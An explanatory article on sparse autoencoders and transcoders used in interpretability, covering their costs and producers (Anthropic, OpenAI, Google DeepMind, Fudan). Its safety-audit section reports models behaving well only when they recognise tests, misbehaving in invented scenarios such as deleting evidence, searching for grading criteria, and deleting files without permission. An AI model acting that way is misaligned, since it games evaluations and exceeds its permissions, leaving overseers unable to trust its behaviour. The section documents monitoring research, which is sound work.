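# Concentration of feature-dictionary production in a few AI labs

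## What a feature dictionary is and what it takes to make one

A feature dictionary is a large learned set of directions that researchers use to describe what happens inside a neural network. Dictionaries are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations. Researchers have used them to look for signs of deception in a language model, to change how a model behaves and to trace the steps behind a particular answer. Training a good one requires computing power, access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and some unusual engineering. A handful of organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, made most of the best-known dictionaries, so they have strongly influenced the terms the field uses to describe its models.

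### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a series of long lists of numbers, called activations, layer by layer. Each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that researchers think the model represents in its activations, such as the text being in French or a line of code having a bug.

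Many neurons, the single units that each output one of those numbers, respond to several unrelated things rather than to one feature. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and making those directions nearly perpendicular. A space of 4,096 dimensions holds only 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions but far more nearly perpendicular ones, and the features interfere little with one another as long as few are active at a time. If the hypothesis is right, single neurons are the wrong units to study, and researchers need another way to find the directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic relied on this hypothesis in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), while conceding that the theory "still isn't that tested". *A Mechanistic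 Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) still described superposition as only a hypothesised cause, and by then other researchers had begun to dispute how much of it real networks contain.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual tool for finding the directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small two-layer network that researchers train on a large sample of another network's activations. Write x for an activation with d entries and n for the width of the SAE, which is the number of latents, or dictionary entries, that it has. The width n is much larger than d. The encoder turns x into a list z that gives the strength of each latent:

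z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from z:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a direction in the space of activations, and these n directions are the dictionary. Training adjusts both matrices to minimise, on average over the sample,

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which increases the loss when many latents are active at once. Templeton and colleagues also multiply each zᵢ by the length of its decoder column, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking z and lengthening the columns. λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction error, and it has no correct value. A high λ gives short descriptions that lose detail, while a low one gives faithful descriptions with too many latents to read. In the three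 SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 of up to 34 million latents were active on an average token, and the active latents together accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

Later SAEs keep the rest of this scheme and mainly change how the encoder picks its latents. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI dropped the penalty and kept only the k largest latents for each token, a rule they call TopK. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) used JumpReLU, a rule from earlier Google DeepMind work that gives each latent its own learned threshold.

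A latent is whatever training produced, and it may or may not match a feature of the network. McDougall and colleagues therefore use separate terms for the two. Anthropic's papers use "feature" for both.

### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure as an SAE, but it describes a step in the network's computation rather than a state. It is trained to predict the output of a layer's MLP (the multilayer perceptron, the part of a layer that transforms each token's activation separately) from the MLP's input. Researchers can then put the transcoder in the MLP's place and follow how one latent feeds into the next.

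A cross-layer transcoder does this for all layers together. In the version that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built at Anthropic, a latent reads from one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The prediction for layer ℓ is therefore a sum over the layers up to it:

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) a(ℓ′), for all ℓ′ ≤ ℓ

where a(ℓ′) lists the latents active at layer ℓ′. A feature that persists through many layers can then appear once in the description instead of twenty times. The price lies in the decoders. With L layers there are L(L+1)/2 of them, so the number of parameters, and in a naive implementation the number of operations, grows with the square of L. A 36-layer model needs 666 decoder matrices, where separate transcoders would need 36.

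In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at ByteDance trained a transcoder on Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer open-weight model (anyone may download its weights). With 32,768 latents per layer, the transcoder has about 94 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the model it describes. Software that decodes only the active latents made each training step 2.9 times faster. Even so, their timings on 128 GPUs imply roughly 4,900 GPU-hours for one run, and they say they went no larger because of limited compute.

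### The bill for one dictionary

Suppose someone wants to train an SAE with 65,536 latents on 4 billion tokens, for a model with 8 billion parameters whose activations have 4,096 entries.

The first step, activation harvesting, is to run the model over the text and save its activations. A model performs about two operations per parameter per token, so running an 8-billion-parameter model over 4 billion tokens takes about 6.4×10¹⁹ operations.

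Storing the activations from a single point in the model at 16 bits per number takes about 33 terabytes (4,096 numbers × 2 bytes × 4 billion tokens). A team can avoid storing them by training the SAE while the model runs and discarding the activations, but it must then rerun the model for every later attempt. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), a largely academic team in Tübingen and Toronto, found in *CLT-Forge* that storing activations is faster once a project reuses them a few times. They compressed a cache of roughly 20 terabytes to about 4, with a 12.5% error in the stored values.

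The encoder and decoder each have 4,096 × 65,536 entries, for a total of 0.54 billion parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token (two to compute the output and four to work out the correction). The total is therefore about 12 × activation size × width × tokens, which here is 1.3×10¹⁹ operations. Ameisen and colleagues convert operations to time by assuming that an Nvidia H100 chip runs at half its peak speed. At that rate, training takes about seven hours on one chip and harvesting takes about 36. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, the two together cost around $130.

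Training a feature dictionary for a small model takes little compute, and small groups do it. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) reports training times of 8.2 hours on one A100, an older Nvidia chip, for an SAE on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and 34.4 hours for a cross-layer transcoder on the same model.

Researchers seldom keep the first dictionary they train, though. They have no agreed measure of a dictionary's quality, so they train several and compare them. The sparsity that a given penalty produces is also hard to predict. Zhuo and colleagues trained one JumpReLU transcoder with a target of 360 active latents per token and got 452. Latents can also die, meaning that they stop activating. In that transcoder 41% were dead, and in the largest SAE of Templeton and colleagues 65% were. Gao and colleagues saw as many as 90% die without countermeasures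 and reduced this to 7% in their largest run. For the Gemma 3 models, McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs of two widths at two sparsity levels for every layer, and up to four widths at three levels for a few chosen layers.

A trained dictionary is a list of directions without names. To label a latent, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active and ask another language model what they have in common. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), a procedure that revises each label over several rounds cost $0.006 per latent with a small labelling model and up to $0.13 with a frontier one. Labelling 65,536 latents this way would cost between $390 and $8,500, which is more than the computing. Single-pass labelling costs about one thirty-fourth as much. In *Semantic Regexes* (2025), one full set of GPT-2 labels cost from $65 to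 $1,088, depending on the labelling model. Checking the labels can cost more than writing them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), scoring accounted for $45 of the roughly $50 spent on 540 latents.

Engineering time is the hardest requirement to estimate. An ordinary SAE fits on one chip, and public code is available to train it. A cross-layer transcoder for a large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers have to split it across many and keep them supplied with data. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that theirs needs more network bandwidth than separate transcoders, by a factor equal to the number of layers in the model. McDougall and colleagues inherited a training codebase from earlier colleagues at Google and still found the engineering harder than for their previous release. Draye and colleagues point out that companies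 such as Anthropic do not publish their training frameworks, so outsiders have to rebuild them.

### From one dictionary to a suite

Anyone who wants to study a whole model needs more than one vantage point. Google DeepMind's practice is to train SAEs at three sites in each layer: the output of the attention heads (the part that moves information between tokens), the output of the MLP and the residual stream. In a 36-layer model that makes 108 dictionaries. If all the activations have 4,096 entries, the numbers are these:

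| | One SAE | 108 SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.54 billion | 58 billion |
| Training operations | 1.3×10¹⁹ | 1.4×10²¹ |
| H100-hours of training | 7 | 770 |
| Stored activations | 33 terabytes | 3,500 terabytes |
| Latents to label | 65,536 | 7.1 million |
| Labelling at $0.006 each | $390 | $42,000 |

One pass of the model yields the activations for all 108 sites at no extra arithmetic, but a team benefits only if it can hold the 3.5 petabytes in the storage row or train 108 SAEs side by side as the data streams past. Otherwise it has to run the model again for each dictionary, and the repeated harvesting takes about five times as much compute as the training. Groups with one or two servers run into these limits well before they reach 108 dictionaries. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) ran on a single A100, where training SAEs for several layers could take multiple days. *Verifying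 Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) used 32 of Nvidia's H200 chips to train transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B, at one site per layer.

Training dictionaries at two widths (16,384 and 262,144) and two sparsity levels for each site would bring the example to 432 dictionaries, 6,600 H100-hours and 60 million latents. The chips would cost about $20,000 at the same assumed rent, and labelling every latent at $0.006 would cost about $360,000. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), who released Google DeepMind's first suite, wrote in *Gemma Scope* that the high cost of such suites limits research outside industry. For a model of this size, the price of chips alone hardly supports that claim, since a funded university group could find $20,000. The claim is much more plausible when storage, labelling and staff are included, or when the model is larger. Gao and colleagues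 found that a larger model needs a wider SAE to reach the same reconstruction error, and producers have since made dictionaries for models as large as Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters.

### Rare concepts and the cost of completeness

Even a full suite of SAEs misses some concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. To see why, they took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and compared how often each one occurs in text with whether a dictionary had a latent for it. Common concepts nearly always had one, and rare ones usually did not. In all three SAEs, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. By that rule, a dictionary would need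 about a billion live latents to have an even chance of including a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

If a concept must appear in the sample a fixed number of times before an SAE learns a latent for it, the sample must also grow in proportion to the number of latents, and compute grows with the square of that number. In the worked example, a billion latents at one site take 2×10²³ operations even with the sample held at 4 billion tokens, in which the rare concept would appear about four times. All 108 sites take 2×10²⁵ operations, about thirty times the 7×10²³ or so needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. Templeton and colleagues also concluded that finding all the features in all of Sonnet's layers would take much more compute than training the model did, and that the field would need far more efficient algorithms.

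This argument's weak point is its assumption that a model has a separate feature for every rare thing it has read about. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong forum discussion, includes estimates based on how many features a network can hold. If capacity grows with the square of the activation size, a model with about 8,200 entries per activation (a guess at Sonnet's size) has room for some 67 million features. Other rules of thumb in the discussion give 8.5 million and 500 million. Under the square rule, the 4,096-wide example has room for about 17 million features. Training 108 dictionaries of that many features would take roughly half the compute used to train the model, which is still far beyond most budgets but no longer out of the question.

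Templeton and colleagues caution that a model may identify New York City by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state", in which case a dictionary with no latent for the city is missing less than it seems to be. They also could not tell whether what matters is a concept's frequency in the model's training text or in the SAE's. If it is the SAE's, a small team could cheaply get latents for the rare concepts of a single field by collecting activations on text from that field.

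### Three barriers, and two claims to keep apart

Making a dictionary therefore takes money, access to the model's weights and skilled labour. A single SAE on a small model costs little. Access to weights is always necessary because harvesting means reading numbers from inside a running model, so nobody outside Anthropic can train a dictionary for Claude without the company's help, whatever their budget. Skilled labour matters most for suites and cross-layer transcoders, where much of the know-how is in private code.

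These barriers explain why there might be few producers, the organisations that train dictionaries. Whether the field also uses few methods is a separate question. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing dictionaries, hosts a joint project in which researchers from five organisations (Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind) replicated and extended one method, Anthropic's way of tracing computations. ByteDance became another producer in November 2026 with a transcoder that changed only the rule Anthropic's architecture uses to select its latents. A field with few producers could also use many methods, for example if one rich laboratory paid several teams to pursue rival decompositions, which are schemes for splitting a network into parts that researchers can study separately. A field becomes a methodological monoculture when most of its people, money and tools depend on one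 method and its assumptions, however many organisations take part.

A reference dictionary is one that many researchers other than its makers use as their starting point. Researchers who cannot afford to train a suite of dictionaries download an existing one, and so adopt its producer's choice of method. A small number of producers can therefore lead to a small number of methods in use.

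## Dictionaries for closed models: Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4

In May and June 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a paper about feature dictionaries for one of its own commercial models. Most earlier SAEs had been trained on small language models, and nobody knew whether the method would work on a large one. Both companies found that it did. Neither company released its large dictionaries, and both models are closed, so outsiders cannot download the weights.

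### Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's interpretability team used an SAE to find readable latents in a one-layer language model. Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model at the time.

All three dictionaries use activations from the residual stream halfway through the model. The residual stream has fewer entries than the MLP layer, so training takes less compute. The team chose the middle of the model because they expected to find abstract features there. They also suspected that some features are spread over several layers. The residual stream includes what earlier layers have contributed to such a feature, but not what later layers will add.

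The team used the training loss as a proxy for quality, then tested whether people could interpret the latents. For four latents, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well about 1,000 passages per latent matched the latent's label. Nearly all the passages with the strongest activations matched, but the team had picked these four latents because they were easy to interpret. The grading can show that a passage mentions the Golden Gate Bridge when the bridge latent fires, but it can't show how often the latent fails to fire on passages that mention the bridge.

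A comparison with neurons is better evidence, because the team drew the samples at random. Opus wrote explanations for 100 latents and 100 neurons, then used each explanation to predict activations it had not been shown. Its predictions were significantly more accurate for the latents. In the smallest SAE, 82% of the latents had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer, so the SAE had not simply rediscovered the neurons.

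The best-known latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum, Sonnet described itself as the bridge. Another latent fires on many kinds of programming error, including division by zero and a misspelled variable in Python, C or Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. Sonnet printed an error message for correct code when this latent was turned up, and gave the output that faulty code would have produced without the fault when it was turned down. This is fairly strong evidence, since the latent both tracks the concept and changes the behaviour in the expected direction.

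Templeton and colleagues also found latents for deception, security flaws and biological weapons. They warn against concluding much from the mere existence of these latents, since the web text used to train models includes discussions of deception.

The number of latents affected which concepts appeared. The smallest SAE had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven, each more specific. A producer that chooses the number of latents therefore also chooses how finely its dictionary divides the model's concepts.

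### GPT-4

A few weeks later, Gao and colleagues described an SAE for GPT-4 with 16 million latents, trained on 40 billion tokens. They belonged to OpenAI's Superalignment team, whose leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, had left the company by publication. The researchers read the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the model, where they expected many features not yet specialised for predicting the next token. About 15 million of the latents were live, more than the 12 million in Anthropic's nominally larger dictionary.

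The paper is mainly about method. From many SAEs of different sizes, the team fitted a formula for the reconstruction error L on GPT-4, as a share of the variance in the activations, given n latents of which k are active at a time:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows, but the second does not depend on n. With 128 active latents, the second term is about 0.18, so if the formula holds beyond the sizes Gao and colleagues tested, even an infinitely large dictionary would leave about 18% of the variance unexplained. They were unsure at first that there should be such a floor, and suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise. If the unexplained variance is noise, the dictionary misses nothing of interest, but if it is structure, no SAE of this type will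 find it at any width, and researchers will need another decomposition.

OpenAI's researchers also tested whether single latents could serve as classifiers on 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying a text's language. On GPT-4, the scores improved as SAE training went on, even though the training never used the task labels. The test assumes that the model itself uses these 61 categories. The researchers ran other tests, including an automatic check of simple explanations for latents, mainly on GPT-2 small, a much older and smaller OpenAI model.

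OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that many of the GPT-4 latents still fired on unrelated things. The SAE also processed text in pieces of only 64 tokens, which they say may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

### Converting lost prediction quality into compute

Reconstruction error treats all variance in an activation alike, whether or not the model uses it. A more demanding test is to replace the activation x with the SAE's version x̂ while the model is running, let the remaining layers continue from there, and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. The usual score compares the damage with that from setting the activation to zero:

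score = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

Here each L is the model's average prediction loss when the activation is set to zero, replaced with the SAE's reconstruction, or left unchanged. The GPT-4 dictionary scores 98.2%, but even a poor SAE scores well on this measure, because setting the residual stream to zero severely damages the model's predictions and makes L_zero very large.

Gao and colleagues proposed a different measure, based on training compute. A developer's scaling curves show how prediction loss falls as training compute rises. The developer can use them to find the compute C_eq at which a model would have had the loss L_SAE, and report C_eq as a share of the compute used to train the real model. For GPT-4 the share was 10%, meaning that with the dictionary in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

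A hypothetical example shows how a score of 98.2% can go with such a large drop in equivalent compute. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2 and zeroing the activation raises it to 12. A score of 98.2% then means that the SAE raises the loss by 0.18, to 2.18. If loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, it falls so slowly that reaching 2.18 takes only (2/2.18)^20, or about 18%, of the compute needed to reach 2.

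The 10% figure covers a single layer and averages over all tokens, so it does not mean that the dictionary explains a tenth of GPT-4, and it does not show which abilities suffered. A dictionary could also score well with latents that nobody can interpret. The figure is still much more informative than 98.2%, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the less flattering number. Outside researchers could not have calculated it, because they had neither a copy of GPT-4 to run with altered activations nor the loss curve for models of its family.

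### Tracing computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025 Anthropic moved from listing latents to tracing how they affect one another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents across all layers to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small commercial model.

Their main tool is the attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead from one prompt to one output. To draw it, they put the transcoder in the place of the model's MLPs and add a correction wherever it falls short, so that the output matches the original exactly. They also hold fixed the pattern by which attention moves information between tokens. With these parts frozen, the effect of latent s on a later latent t is a simple product:

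A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the strength of the earlier latent and w(s→t) is the weight of the connection. The total input to a latent is the sum of the arrows that point to it. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and costs about 20% of the explained behaviour.

Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku outputs "Austin". The graph has a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, as well as a shortcut that skips Texas. To test the path through Texas, the researchers suppressed the Texas latents in Haiku itself and switched on California latents from a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku then output "Sacramento". In another case, the researchers had Haiku complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break before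 the second line, and changing them there altered the second line's last word.

Lindsey and colleagues present these as selected successes. Their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found planned rhymes in about half of the poems. The graphs also don't show why the model moved information from one token to another, because attention is frozen. The paper on the method reports that when the transcoder replaces the MLPs, the next token matches the original model's in about 50% of cases, but that figure is for an 18-layer research model, not Haiku.

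### What outsiders could check

The three projects released different things:

| | Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | GPT-4 (2024) | Claude 3.5 Haiku (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | One | One | Two |
| Online viewer | Example passages for latents | Example passages for latents, also for GPT-2 small | Interactive attribution graphs |
| Code | None | SAE code | Viewer code; two months later, a tracing library for open-weight models |
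| Dictionaries for a small model | None | Full set for GPT-2 small | None with the papers |
| The large dictionary | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| Model weights and activations | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |

Anthropic also withheld Sonnet's size and left the units off some plots, for what Templeton and colleagues call safety and competitive reasons.

Outsiders could test the labs' methods on open models. OpenAI's code lets anyone train a TopK SAE and check whether its latents keep activating. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that generates attribution graphs for popular open-weight models, with a viewer on Neuronpedia.

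Outsiders can only partly check claims about the closed models themselves. They can open a viewer and judge whether a label fits the passages shown, but they cannot enter a new passage to see which latents activate. They also cannot repeat the steering experiments with latents of their own choosing or recalculate the 10% figure for GPT-4.

Open models provide some indirect evidence about Haiku. *ADAG* (2026), a paper on automatically labelling attribution graphs, reports that researchers found very similar two-step circuitry for the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses the same sentence as an example for Gemma 2 2B, with a public cross-layer transcoder of about 2.5 million latents, a twelfth the size of Haiku's. These results make the Haiku account more believable because they suggest that language models often answer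 this kind of question in two steps. But they don't test Haiku itself, so they would look the same even if Anthropic had made a mistake about it.

### Dictionaries in safety audits

By late 2025 Anthropic was using dictionaries to examine new models before release. It reports this work in system cards, which developers publish with a model to describe its abilities and risks.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an attempt to find out whether the model behaves well only because it recognises tests. Researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a version from partway through post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour. They compared an early version with the final one to see which latents had become more active on tests of misconduct. Latents for fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and discussions of AI safety were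 among those whose activity increased most.

They next suppressed these latents, along with six related ones. The main test used 100 invented scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence against itself. Normally, Sonnet 4.5 remarked that the scenario looked like a test more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the latents made such remarks less common, and suppressing some directions raised the misconduct rate to as much as 8 or 9%. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios without any suppression. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random latents with equal force, which produced no misconduct.

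The control makes it unlikely that just any strong disturbance would have had the same effect. But the results varied a good deal between tests. Misconduct rose only to a few percent on a set of 50 research-sabotage prompts and stayed at zero on a set about financial crimes. Anthropic also could not rule out that the directions mix awareness of tests with good behaviour, in which case suppressing them would make the model behave worse directly, not only by reducing its awareness of tests.

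The experiment did not strictly require a dictionary, because the team also used four directions that had similar effects and took almost no work to make. The team got each direction by subtracting the activations for one short prompt from those for another, such as "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario". The dictionary was more useful earlier, when the researchers did not yet know what had changed during training. Templeton and colleagues had written in 2024 that one advantage of dictionaries is that they can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for.

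Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a larger operation. Researchers trained an SAE on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model and chose latents for a list of worrying concepts, including deception and cheating on tasks. At intervals during training, they sampled transcripts and flagged any in which one of these latents reached the top 1% of its usual range. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and removed uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only reading about deception. People then reviewed the most concerning groups. In one transcript, a latent for "strategic manipulation" fired while the model was searching the file system for the criteria used to grade its work.

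These examples show that the method can find real misconduct. But they are a small selection, and without the false-alarm rate or an estimate of what the latents missed, an outsider cannot tell how well the monitoring works.

Anthropic is the only producer of dictionaries for Claude, but by this time it was also using other methods. The same investigation used directions for emotions and personality traits, which need no SAE, and a version of the model trained to describe activations in ordinary language. When the researchers looked for causes of destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, the emotion and personality directions had the clearest effects, while the dictionary latents encouraged bad behaviour in some contexts and discouraged it in others. Anthropic later published a version of the description method, and its *Natural language autoencoders* provides the code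 and a viewer for several open models.

The system cards give few details about the dictionaries. For Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic gives the SAE's rough depth and the stage of training it came from. One of the Sonnet 4.5 latents is numbered 1,016,802, so that dictionary probably had at least a million latents. In the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish evaluations from real use. Anthropic could have found this with a dictionary, a pair of contrasting prompts or a simple classifier. An SAE describes the activations of a particular model, so outsiders can't infer anything about later models from the existence of one for Mythos Preview. The same is true of GPT-4 and its successors.

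### Cost or access?

Cost probably doesn't explain why only Anthropic and OpenAI made these dictionaries. By a rough estimate, a large foundation or a group of universities could have paid for the GPT-4 dictionary. OpenAI has not published the number of entries in GPT-4's activations. If it is 12,288, as in GPT-3, the earlier formula for SAE training gives about 9×10²² operations. At the speed and rent assumed earlier, that is around 52,000 hours on an H100 chip, or $160,000. Running GPT-4 over 40 billion tokens, trial runs and salaries would add to this, and the total might well be several times higher.

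Outsiders could not have bought the activations at any price, though. They can make a dictionary for a closed model only if its developer gives them access, as OpenAI has recently done with a few groups. Cost may still explain why one closed developer makes dictionaries and another does not. For a project like the Haiku transcoder, staff time is probably a larger cost than chips.

Releasing the dictionary without the model would help outsiders only a little. They could study the geometry of the latents, such as which directions lie close together, but they could not find out when any latent fires without activations to feed into the encoder. The decoder would also reveal how many dimensions the model's activations have, which gives a clue to the model's size, and Anthropic considers that size confidential. A developer could instead let researchers submit text and send back a list of the active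 latents, so that they could test labels on their own passages without receiving the weights.

Research on a closed model also depends on a single producer. If a team at OpenAI or Anthropic drops a line of research on its own model, no other group can continue it. Anthropic has since changed its priorities.

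## Public dictionaries from Google DeepMind, Fudan and Alibaba

Anyone with enough compute can train a dictionary for an open-weight model. Google DeepMind, Alibaba and a group led by Fudan University in Shanghai have each trained and published dictionaries for every layer of at least one such model. Researchers can download these in minutes, so the three producers probably have more influence on everyday research than the makers of the better-known dictionaries for Claude and GPT-4.

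### Gemma Scope

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in 2024 for Gemma 2, its open-weight model family at the time. Most earlier SAEs for modern models covered a single layer. Lieberum and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to trace a computation through a whole model, so they trained SAEs at three sites in every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions, and also covered a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter version. The main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total. Each SAE comes at several levels of sparsity, which brings the full count to more than 2,000.

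Every site in the 9-billion-parameter model has one SAE with about 16,000 latents and one with about 131,000. At one layer, researchers can compare SAEs of seven widths, from 16,000 latents to a million, and see broad latents split into narrower ones.

The team saved the activations to disk before training the dictionaries. At 32 bits per number, 8 billion tokens from one site in the 9-billion-parameter model fill about 100 tebibytes, and the project saved about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22,500 terabytes) in total. It used more than 20% as much compute as OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

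That compute figure looks right. The earlier formula for SAE training gives about 6×10²² operations for the published list of SAEs, if each comes at five sparsity levels. This is about a fifth of the 3.14×10²³ or so operations used to train GPT-3. Nearly half of the total went to the 131,000-latent SAEs for the 9-billion-parameter model, and about 30% went to million-latent SAEs at just six layers.

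### What the first suite would cost at today's prices

A chip that sustains 4×10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak speed, needs 44,000 hours to perform 6.3×10²² operations. In late November 2026 an H100 rented for $2.95 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The hourly rate for standard storage in Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* works out at about $0.02 per gibibyte per month. For someone who rents everything, these prices give the following estimate:

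| Item | Quantity | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 44,000 H100-hours | $130,000 |
| Storage for one month | 20 PiB | $420,000 |
| Storage for three months | 20 PiB | $1.26 million |

Storage is the larger expense, exceeding the cost of renting the chips after about nine days. The rental price is less certain than the storage price, but this uncertainty doesn't change the result. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a typical advertised rate of $3.53 an hour for mid-October, well above the rate for completed rentals. A year earlier, one-year contracts cost as little as $1.70 an hour, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Across that range, renting the chips costs between $75,000 and $155,000. The estimate leaves out salaries and failed runs, which could easily cost more than the chips.

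Lieberum and colleagues, by contrast, calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than regenerating them. At public prices, however, storage costs more. Running the 9-billion-parameter model over 8 billion tokens takes about 100 hours on one chip, or $300, whereas storing the activations from a single site for ten days costs about $680. Google presumably pays much less for its own disks than it charges customers, and its harvesting may have run far more slowly than this calculation assumes.

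An outside team could avoid most of the bill by storing no data. It could train all the SAEs for one site during a single run of the model, then run the model again for the next site. The extra harvesting would cost about $45,000, bringing the total for chips to roughly $175,000. The team could not then retrain SAEs at will, which is partly why Lieberum and colleagues stored their data. Still, a well-funded university group could afford to train the SAEs this way once, provided nothing had to be redone.

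### Gemma Scope 2

In December 2025 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a much larger suite for Gemma 3. It covers every layer of all five Gemma 3 sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both the base and chat-tuned versions. McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters. Storing that much data for a month costs about $2 million at the same list price.

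The compute is harder to estimate. If the team used 8 billion tokens per dictionary, as for most of the original Gemma Scope, the wide dictionaries (262,144 latents) for the base version of the 27-billion-parameter model would have taken about 8×10²² operations, more than the entire original suite.

The suite also has more kinds of dictionary. Each layer has transcoders, some with a skip connection, a direct linear path from input to output that leaves the latents to describe only what the MLP does beyond a linear transformation. Each model also has crosscoders for four of its layers. A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE that learns one set of latents for several layers together.

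Cross-layer transcoders exist only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, probably because larger ones would take much more compute. The 27-billion-parameter model has 62 layers, so its cross-layer transcoder would need 1,953 decoder matrices, compared with 351 for the 1-billion-parameter model, which has 26 layers. Its activations are also nearly five times as long. With the same number of latents per layer, the larger transcoder would have about 26 times as many parameters. McDougall and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders give simpler attribution graphs than single-layer ones on the 1-billion-parameter model, but anyone tracing computations in the largest Gemma can only use single-layer ones.

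Most of the training recipe came from the first suite. The two main changes were Matryoshka training and a penalty on latents that fire too often. The penalty removed all latents active on more than 10% of tokens. In Matryoshka training, the first latents in the list must rebuild the activation reasonably well on their own before the rest add detail. This makes a general latent less likely to fail to fire wherever a more specific one does. Google DeepMind had by then become less interested in basic SAE research, but still expected the suite to be useful to others.

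### Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) is a suite of 256 dictionaries for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, trained by researchers at Fudan University, the Shanghai Innovation Institute and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. For each layer, it covers the same three sites as Gemma Scope and adds a transcoder, each in two widths (about 32,000 and 128,000 latents).

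The Shanghai team generated activations during training instead of storing them. Their software runs the language model until a buffer in memory is full, trains the SAE on a random half of the buffer, and then refills it. This method can train an SAE on an 8-billion-parameter model with a single A100, but the team had to generate the same activations again for each SAE width.

He and colleagues don't say how much text they used for training in total. For each billion tokens, training 256 dictionaries of these widths would take roughly 2,100 to 3,600 H100-hours, depending on whether each run of the language model stops at the required layer. This would cost $6,000 to $11,000 at the November price. With 8 billion tokens, the suite would cost $50,000 to $84,000, which is a plausible sum for an academic group.

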